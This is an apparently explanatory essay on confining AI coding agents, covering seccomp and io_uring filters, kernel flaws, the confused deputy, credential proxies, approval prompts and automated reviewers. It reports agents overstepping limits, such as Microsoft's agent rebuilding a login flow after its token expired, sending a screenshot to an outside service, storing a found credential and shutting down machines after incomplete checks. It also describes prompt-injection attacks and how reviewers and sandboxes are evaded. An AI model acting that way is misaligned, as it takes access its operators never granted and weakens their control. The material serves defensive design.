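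Axboe's change lets a process attach a small filter to each type of operation. According to the Linux manual page *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)*, a filter can cover every ring that a process creates afterwards. Child processes inherit the filter, and nobody can remove it. A harness could therefore install such filters before loading bash, as it can with seccomp. Linus Torvalds merged the change on 10 February (*History log of /linux/io_uring/bpf_filter.h*), and it became part of Linux 7.0. In an early version, if a process tried to add restrictions and failed, the kernel also discarded the restrictions already in force. The developers had fixed this bug by the end of March, according to a copy of the kernel's change log from Radix Linux (2026).

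Unlike seccomp, the new filters can safely check some values that the program passed by pointer, because the kernel copies a request's data into its own memory before running the filter. In the version that Axboe submitted, these values were some of the options for opening files. The filters could also check the type of socket, but not the file's name or the server's address, so they could not distinguish the installation from the upload either. Docker's documentation still lists all three io_uring calls as blocked.

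### Kernel flaws that profiles blocked and missed

A system-call list prevents kernel attacks that need a call outside the list. Two flaws from spring 2026 show how much this protection depends on which call an attack needs. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) describe their effect on Google's hosted Kubernetes service. The service's Autopilot clusters apply a default seccomp profile to every container, but operators normally have to turn it on themselves in Standard clusters.

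The default profile did not stop Copy Fail, the cryptographic interface flaw that Docker spent several releases trying to block. An attack must call *socket*, with that interface's number as its first argument, and *splice*, which moves data between files, pipes and sockets. The profile allowed both calls, so the flaw affected Autopilot and Standard clusters.

The default profile blocked one form of DirtyFrag, which Google Cloud announced on 11 May. This form attacks *esp4*, a part of the kernel that handles encrypted network traffic, and requires the right to administer a network. An ordinary process can get this right by calling *unshare* to create a new namespace, but the profile refuses that call. Containers under the profile were therefore safe from this form unless their operator had granted them the right directly. Google Cloud added corrected versions of its system to the bulletin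 on 24 June, so the profile may have protected some containers for weeks.

| Flaw | What an attack needs | Containers under Google's default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) | *socket* for the cryptographic interface, and *splice* | Exposed |
| DirtyFrag, esp4 form (CVE-2026-43284) | *unshare*, or network administration rights | Safe unless the operator granted those rights |
| DirtyFrag, rxrpc form (CVE-2026-43500) | A kernel module for the rxrpc network protocol | Exposed on Ubuntu; safe on Google's own system, which lacks the module |

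Google Cloud reports two more flaws from the same spring, CVE-2026-23274 and CVE-2026-23351, that affected Standard clusters but not Autopilot clusters with default settings. It warns that an Autopilot container could be vulnerable if its operator turned off the seccomp profile or granted it network administration rights.

*Dirty Frag* reports a vendor's test in which an unprivileged user ran the esp4 attack in a Docker container with seccomp switched on and gained full control in under two seconds. It explains that the profile permitted the calls the attack needed. This seems to contradict the bulletin on DirtyFrag, but Docker's default profile refuses *unshare* to ordinary containers, so the test probably used a looser profile or a container with extra rights. Operators can tell little about a container's safety from seccomp being on unless they also know what the profile allows.

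Like the default, a profile recorded from an agent would have refused *unshare*, provided that nothing in the trial created a namespace. But Codex and Claude Code use bubblewrap for their sandboxes, and bubblewrap has to create namespaces. A trial that recorded the harness along with its commands might therefore have put the dangerous calls on the list of allowed calls.

A recorded profile could have protected against Copy Fail better than Docker's. A list of system-call names alone would have allowed *socket*, because every download needs it, but a filter can also check the type of socket, which is a plain number. If the operator had recorded these numbers and allowed only the types seen in the trial, the kernel would probably have blocked the cryptographic interface, which few programs use, before anyone knew about the flaw.

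The same operator could also have blocked *socketcall*, which Docker had to keep for old 32-bit programs. The call remains a risk even in containers without such programs, because a 64-bit program can make it too. An operator whose agents never run 32-bit programs has no reason to allow it.

Changing a profile can also be faster than fixing the kernel. The details of Copy Fail became public before many Linux distributions had a fix ready. Docker reports that for several days its users could protect themselves only by building a new kernel or updating the container software. The update requires restarting Docker but not the whole machine.

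A profile can stop only attacks that need a system call it blocks. Google Cloud advises customers not to rely on containers as a security boundary because "container breakout vulnerabilities are very common". It recommends GKE Sandbox, which puts gVisor between the container and the host's kernel. None of the flaws above affected containers that used GKE Sandbox.

### Protecting the kernel and protecting data

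Rules about files and network destinations can distinguish the two scripts in the table. If a Landlock ruleset doesn't allow access to the directory with the user's keys, the upload fails at *openat*. If a proxy permits only the package registry, the upload fails when the script tries to reach the attacker's server. The installation works under both rules, and neither rule depends on the length of the system-call list.

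A rule that limits destinations may still not protect the key, because many registries accept uploads as well as downloads and a script could publish the key as part of a package. *Sandlock* can also filter web requests by method and path, so it could allow downloads from a registry while refusing uploads. For encrypted connections, which most registries use, this filtering works only if the confined programs trust a certificate from the sandbox, because its proxy has to decrypt the traffic.

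Sandlock can also divide a task into stages with different permissions. One stage might read private files without network access, and another might use the network without access to those files. Data passes between them only through a pipe the developer sets up. This separation directly limits where data can go, which a list of system calls cannot do. The separation doesn't help if the developer sends private data through the pipe and the networked stage passes it on.

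File and network rules depend on the kernel working correctly. Copy Fail, a kernel flaw, let a process change the in-memory copy of any file it could read. A rule making the system's programs read-only would not have protected them, because the flaw bypassed the kernel's normal write checks. A seccomp profile also protects the file and network rules by blocking access to kernel code that an attacker could use in this way.

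An operator can judge each call by whether it reaches kernel code that the agent's work doesn't need. An ordinary build works without *unshare*, the io_uring calls and unusual types of socket, so the filter should refuse them. An agent that downloads packages needs *connect*, so that call should stay on the list, with a proxy to limit which servers the agent can reach. A sandbox that needs namespaces for its own setup can create them before it applies the filter, so that only the generated code is blocked from creating more.

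## Whose privileges should generated code run with?

Generated code usually starts with far more access than it needs, so rules about files and network destinations have to remove a lot of it. When a developer runs an agent on a laptop without a sandbox, the harness and every script the model writes run under the developer's account. In the build example, build.py needs the project's files, git and the compiler. It can also read the developer's SSH keys, cloud access tokens, browser profile and every other project on the disk, because the kernel checks which account a process runs under, not what the process is for.

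Security engineers use the term ambient authority for permissions that a program has merely because of the user account it runs under. Ambient authority conflicts with the principle of least privilege, which dates from the 1970s and holds that every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. Following this principle limits the damage from mistakes and attacks, though it does not prevent them, and leaves fewer programs to examine afterwards.

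*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains why ordinary operating systems make it difficult to give each script its own rights. Most attach to each file a list of the accounts that may use it. Somebody has to keep these lists up to date, which is practical for a stable set of accounts but not for processes that come and go every second. A company can create a separate account for its agent, so that the agent's scripts can't read a developer's private files. But a script that formats a table will still have the same rights as one that deploys a new version of the product.

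### The confused deputy

Ambient authority is especially dangerous when a program acts on other people's instructions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an example from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler had permission to write to the system directory where it was installed, because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

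Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, its user and its installation, and could not indicate which one it was using. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because some users had good reasons to write to that directory and the directory contained other sensitive files. Tymshare's engineers added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but some of their programs soon needed more than two.

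Suppose a user asks an agent to fix the build, and a comment in a downloaded source file contains a hidden instruction to upload the user's SSH key. The attacker isn't allowed to read the key, but the agent runs with the user's rights, which include reading it. The model receives both people's instructions as text in the same conversation. If it follows the attacker's, the kernel treats the access as the user's account opening the user's file. Tymshare's programmers could at least make the compiler specify whose authority it was using. A model can't do this reliably, because the attack works by getting it to treat the attacker's instruction as the user's.

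Delegation makes unauthorized tasks harder to notice. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a sub-agent receives the main agent's request where a user's message would normally be, so every task looks authorized to the sub-agent. Claude Code therefore checks the request before the main agent hands it over.

Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its use. The operator gives the compiler one for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for the debugging output. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot give one to the compiler.

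Open files on Linux can work much the same way. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, describes a launcher that opens the debugging file with its own limited rights and passes the open file to the compiler. In the build example, bash already gives *tail* its input this way, through one end of a pipe, so *tail* does not need permission to open any of the user's documents. But git and gcc open many files by name, and nobody could pass them all in advance, so a sandbox has to limit which files those programs can open by name.

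A program can also give another program access by accident if it passes on an open file. According to shayon.dev, researchers found in 2024 that runc, the program that starts most containers, could leave such a file open, which let containers reach the host's file system.

### Moving the harness out of the sandbox

The harness often holds the most valuable credentials, such as the key for the model provider and tokens for code hosting and cloud services. If it shares a container with generated code, an attacker may only need to get the model to read its own environment variables. Anthropic originally built Managed Agents, its hosted agent service, this way. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an attacker with the tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. Narrower tokens would have limited the damage, but Anthropic did not want to rely on assumptions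 about what an increasingly capable model could not do with such tokens. It moved the harness out of the container instead. The harness now sends the container a command and gets text back, as it does with any other tool.

Microsoft adopted a similar design for Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and fixes problems in cloud systems, after a failure that involved no attacker. When its GitHub token expired during an early test, the agent read the harness's source code, reconstructed the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens to disk. Microsoft now runs generated code and tools in a separate microVM for each agent and keeps the harness, policies and credentials outside it.

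Moving the harness alone would not prevent a repeat, because a model may be able to write a login procedure without seeing the harness's source code. Network rules also matter. Microsoft's VMs can contact only approved destinations, and that restriction would also have prevented another of the agent's mistakes, when it uploaded a screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet because it had no tool for reading images.

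OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends keeping authentication, billing, audit logs and human review outside the sandbox. A harness inside the sandbox can edit files directly, and *Sandbox Agents* describes this setup as convenient for prototypes. A harness outside the sandbox can start work before the sandbox exists. Anthropic reports that separating the two reduced the median wait for the model's first output by about 60 percent, because sessions no longer wait for a container they may never use.

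The local versions of Codex and Claude Code already run the harness outside the sandbox that confines shell commands. However, the harness runs under the user's account on the same machine, so a command that escapes the sandbox can access everything the user can.

### Credentials that scripts can use but not read

A script in a sandbox may still need to download from a private repository or upload a change. If the token is in the sandbox, every script and installed package there can read it. Microsoft therefore keeps the token outside and has a proxy add it to the request. A *git push* works like this:

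1. git asks for a credential in the usual way and receives a handle, a stand-in value that is useless anywhere else.
2. git sends its request, including the handle, to a proxy outside the VM.
3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the current tool call, that nobody has used it before, and that it covers this repository and this operation.
4. The proxy replaces the handle with a short-lived token and forwards the request.

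git needs no changes, and the token never enters the VM's memory, files or logs. The security company CrowdStrike also adds credentials at a proxy, according to CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution*.

Anthropic uses a proxy and a separate vault for most services, but a simpler method for git. It uses the repository's token to clone the repository and builds the token into git's connection settings, so that git can push and pull without the model handling the token. Anthropic does not explain where the token is stored. If it were in an ordinary settings file inside the sandbox, generated code could read it.

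Every process started by a tool call may be able to use that call's handle, so a malicious script could use it before git does, though only for the approved repository and operation. The proxy must also reject credentials it did not supply. Otherwise, a script could use the attacker's own token for an approved code-hosting site to upload the user's data to the attacker's account there.

A proxy also does not stop the agent from finding secrets in the material it works on. Microsoft's agent found a credential in a customer's repository, quoted it in its findings, and saved it to its long-term memory with a note never to use it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model receives it, but the filter can remove only the secrets it recognizes.

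An agent that several people share adds another kind of confused deputy. A user who may only view a system could ask the agent to change it, or teach the agent something that affects an administrator's later session. Microsoft's rule is that the sandbox may reduce the caller's authority but the agent must never increase it:

```
rights of the script  ⊆  rights of the caller  ∩  limits of the sandbox
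```

The platform applies the rule before the model starts work, by choosing the tools, memory and credentials available to that caller. A viewer's session then has no credential for making changes, whatever the model does.

### Installing, testing, debugging and building containers

Package installation and testing should run with different credentials, just as they should have different network rules. Installing a private package may require a token for reading from a registry, but ordinary tests of the same project do not. Neither needs a token for publishing packages. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends starting a sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the current task needs. It also suggests allowing reads outside the project only while the sandbox is starting, where possible.

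Debugging usually needs less privilege than it seems to. A debugger can read and change another process's memory, but it needs no extra privilege to do this to a program it started under the same account. A debugger might also attach to the harness and read its tokens. Keeping the harness outside the sandbox prevents this and still lets generated code debug its own programs.

System packages are harder to install because they normally require administrator rights. If the project's needs are known, the operator can install the packages in the sandbox's image beforehand. Otherwise, the agent can act as administrator inside a microVM.

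On a standard Linux installation, permission to build containers with the *docker* command amounts to administrator rights on the host. The command sends requests to a background service that runs as administrator, and a script that can contact the service can use it to start a container with access to the host's whole file system. It is safer to run the service inside the agent's VM or use a build service on another machine.

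CrowdStrike's policy, for example, combines these choices. Its agents run in disposable VMs, where they may use debuggers and build local containers. They need a person's approval to install system packages or start privileged containers, and the system refuses the request if nobody answers in time. They may not publish container images. CrowdStrike reports that none of its agents has escaped, but it sells security products and doesn't say how many tests it ran.

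### When adding isolation requires privilege

A developer whose agent already runs in a container may want a second sandbox around each command, so that one script can't interfere with another. Setting up the inner sandbox can require privileges the container doesn't have.

If the inner sandbox gives each command its own list of processes, it has to mount a new copy of /proc, the file system from which programs read that list. Mounting normally requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a Linux capability that also lets a process create most kinds of namespace and perform many unrelated administrative operations.

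A user namespace can avoid the need for CAP_SYS_ADMIN on the host. It gives processes a separate set of user IDs, so a process can be user 0, the administrator, inside the namespace and ordinary user 1000 outside it. The kernel lets the process mount certain file systems inside the namespace but still treats it as user 1000 when it opens the host's files. But user namespaces also expose more of the kernel, so Docker's default profile stops containers from creating them.

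Developers who run into these restrictions sometimes turn on Docker's privileged mode to clear the error, which shayon.dev warns against. Privileged mode grants every capability, turns off the seccomp filter and gives the container access to the host's devices. Each command gets a separate process list, but the container loses most of its protection. If generated code then escapes the inner sandbox, it may be able to take over the host.

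| Way to add a sandbox inside a container | What the operator has to permit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock and seccomp | Usually nothing extra | Commands still share one process list |
| User namespace | Creation of user namespaces | More kernel code is reachable |
| CAP_SYS_ADMIN | One very broad capability | An escape from the inner sandbox gains that capability |
| Privileged mode | All capabilities and devices, and no seccomp filter | An escape from the inner sandbox can lead to control of the host |

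shayon.dev recommends granting only the capability that is needed or choosing a kind of isolation that does not need privileges on the host. Even a single capability should belong only to the small program that sets up the inner sandbox. That program can create the namespaces, mount the file systems, give up its privileges and only then load the generated code.

The *no_new_privs* flag stops generated code from regaining privileges through a program such as *sudo*. The *sudo* file has a set-user-ID marker, which makes the program start with administrator rights no matter who runs it. The kernel ignores such markers once the flag is set, and nothing can clear the flag, so knowing the password or finding a bug in *sudo* does not help.

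The flag does not take away privileges that a process already has, so a script that starts as administrator remains administrator. It also does not stop a script from creating a user namespace, or from getting a privileged service that is already running, such as the Docker daemon, to act for it.

### Why approving a command by name says little

Many harnesses ask the user before running a command that could do damage. In the build example, the user would see one line, `python3 build.py`, and approving it would allow all nine processes. The line does not show what build.py contains, whether the model has just changed it, or which programs it starts. NVIDIA points out that a harness can check a command and its arguments but cannot observe the processes the command starts. An attacker can therefore use a permitted program to run a forbidden one.

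Permanent approvals widen the gap. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" allows nearly anything, because Python can delete files, contact servers and start other programs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found such rules among a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. The figures are 43 percent for rules that allow an interpreter and 5 percent for rules that allow every shell command.

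NVIDIA advises never remembering an approval, since an attacker may later exploit what the user allowed for a good reason. OpenAI is more lenient in its own use of Codex, letting employees approve a type of action for a whole session, according to its *Running Codex safely*. NVIDIA's rule is safer if people read each request, but it also produces more requests, which people may then read less carefully.

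Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97 percent. Most commands are harmless, so these figures alone do not prove that users are careless. OpenAI's automated reviewer reads the requests it receives and still approves about 99 percent of them.

A controlled test by Anthropic is better evidence. The company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one asking to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. The decline during a session still suggests that repeated prompts make people less attentive.

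People do seem to read some approval requests. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the model presents. A plan describes the intended result, which a user can compare with what they asked for, whereas a shell command often shows only the next step.

### Automated reviewers

In 2026, the main coding agents began replacing many approval prompts with a second model that reviews each risky action. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August, and began extending it to most of its other apps in late October.

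Codex first runs a command inside its sandbox. If the command needs access beyond the sandbox, a separate model decides whether to approve it based on the user's request, the environment and the likely effects. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from use at OpenAI, in which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. In four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, so it had to stop for the user only three times instead of 720.

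Most of the reduction in work comes from the sandbox, which lets more than nine in ten actions proceed without going to any reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users that if too many routine actions need review, they should change the sandbox's limits before making the reviewer more lenient.

Claude Code's reviewer tries to judge what a command will do, not just its name. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer considers the script's contents. When auto mode is on, Claude Code also ignores the user's broad rules for interpreters, which would let commands skip the review. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic leaves these out so that neither the agent nor text planted by an attacker can persuade the reviewer to approve an action.

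The reviewer still sees only part of the process tree. For instance, the agent is allowed to install packages that the project already lists, but the scripts inside those packages might not appear in the conversation, and only the sandbox limits what they can do.

In Anthropic's test with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The testers approved 800 of those 937 and blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Adding human review would therefore have raised the block rate by less than one percentage point, and 110 commands would have passed both checks.

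The reviewer did worse on real mistakes. Anthropic's engineers collected 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 30 percent. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of proposed changes does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic describes auto mode as an improvement for people who would otherwise turn the prompts off, but not a substitute for careful human review of important systems.

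Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review caught 90.3 percent of invented cases in which an agent went too far and 99.3 percent of three kinds of prompt injection. When they included attacks that delete or alter data, the prompt injection figure fell to 90.2 percent, partly because the reviewer rated some of those actions as not serious enough to block. Testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Because the reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox, it cannot prevent damage inside the project.

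Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections, with 720 attempts per model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. The Claude result is weak evidence of auto mode's effect, because the success rate against Claude models without it was only 0.09 percent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate without Auto-review was 19.03 percent, but that test used Codex's full-access mode, so the sandbox may account for part of the difference.

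Even an agent limited to permitted commands can make a bad decision when it is missing information. Microsoft told its agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service failed after the third check, but the agent recalled a similar case in which shutting down had been safe and went ahead. Microsoft is now building a reviewer that considers the command, the machine it affects, and whether the evidence is complete and recent. For now, a person must approve every change to a production system, and the agent may not delete anything.

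### Files that programs outside the sandbox trust

In July 2026, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported Pillar Security's finding that programs outside a sandbox may later trust files an agent wrote inside it. The sandbox limits the agent's privileges, but a program outside it that uses those files runs with the user's privileges.

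The first part of the remedy is to stop generated code from changing files that other programs treat as settings or instructions. NVIDIA recommends blocking writes to an agent's configuration files anywhere, including inside the project, and not letting the user approve an exception from within the editor. A user who wants to change such a file should edit it directly. Codex and Claude Code already protect some of these files.

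However, a list of protected files will never be complete, and the agent is supposed to edit some of the files that other programs run. In the build example, making build.py read-only would prevent the agent from fixing it. VirtusLab notes that developers run build scripts, test programs and package scripts during normal work, often long after an agent has changed them, which makes it hard to trace the damage back to the agent.

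The second part is therefore to run any program that uses the agent's files under the same limits as the agent. NVIDIA advises putting the whole editor in the sandbox, along with its extensions and any scripts it starts automatically. A developer can also run the project's builds and tests there until somebody has reviewed the agent's changes. The review needs to cover build scripts and settings as carefully as the program itself, because they run with the developer's full privileges once accepted.
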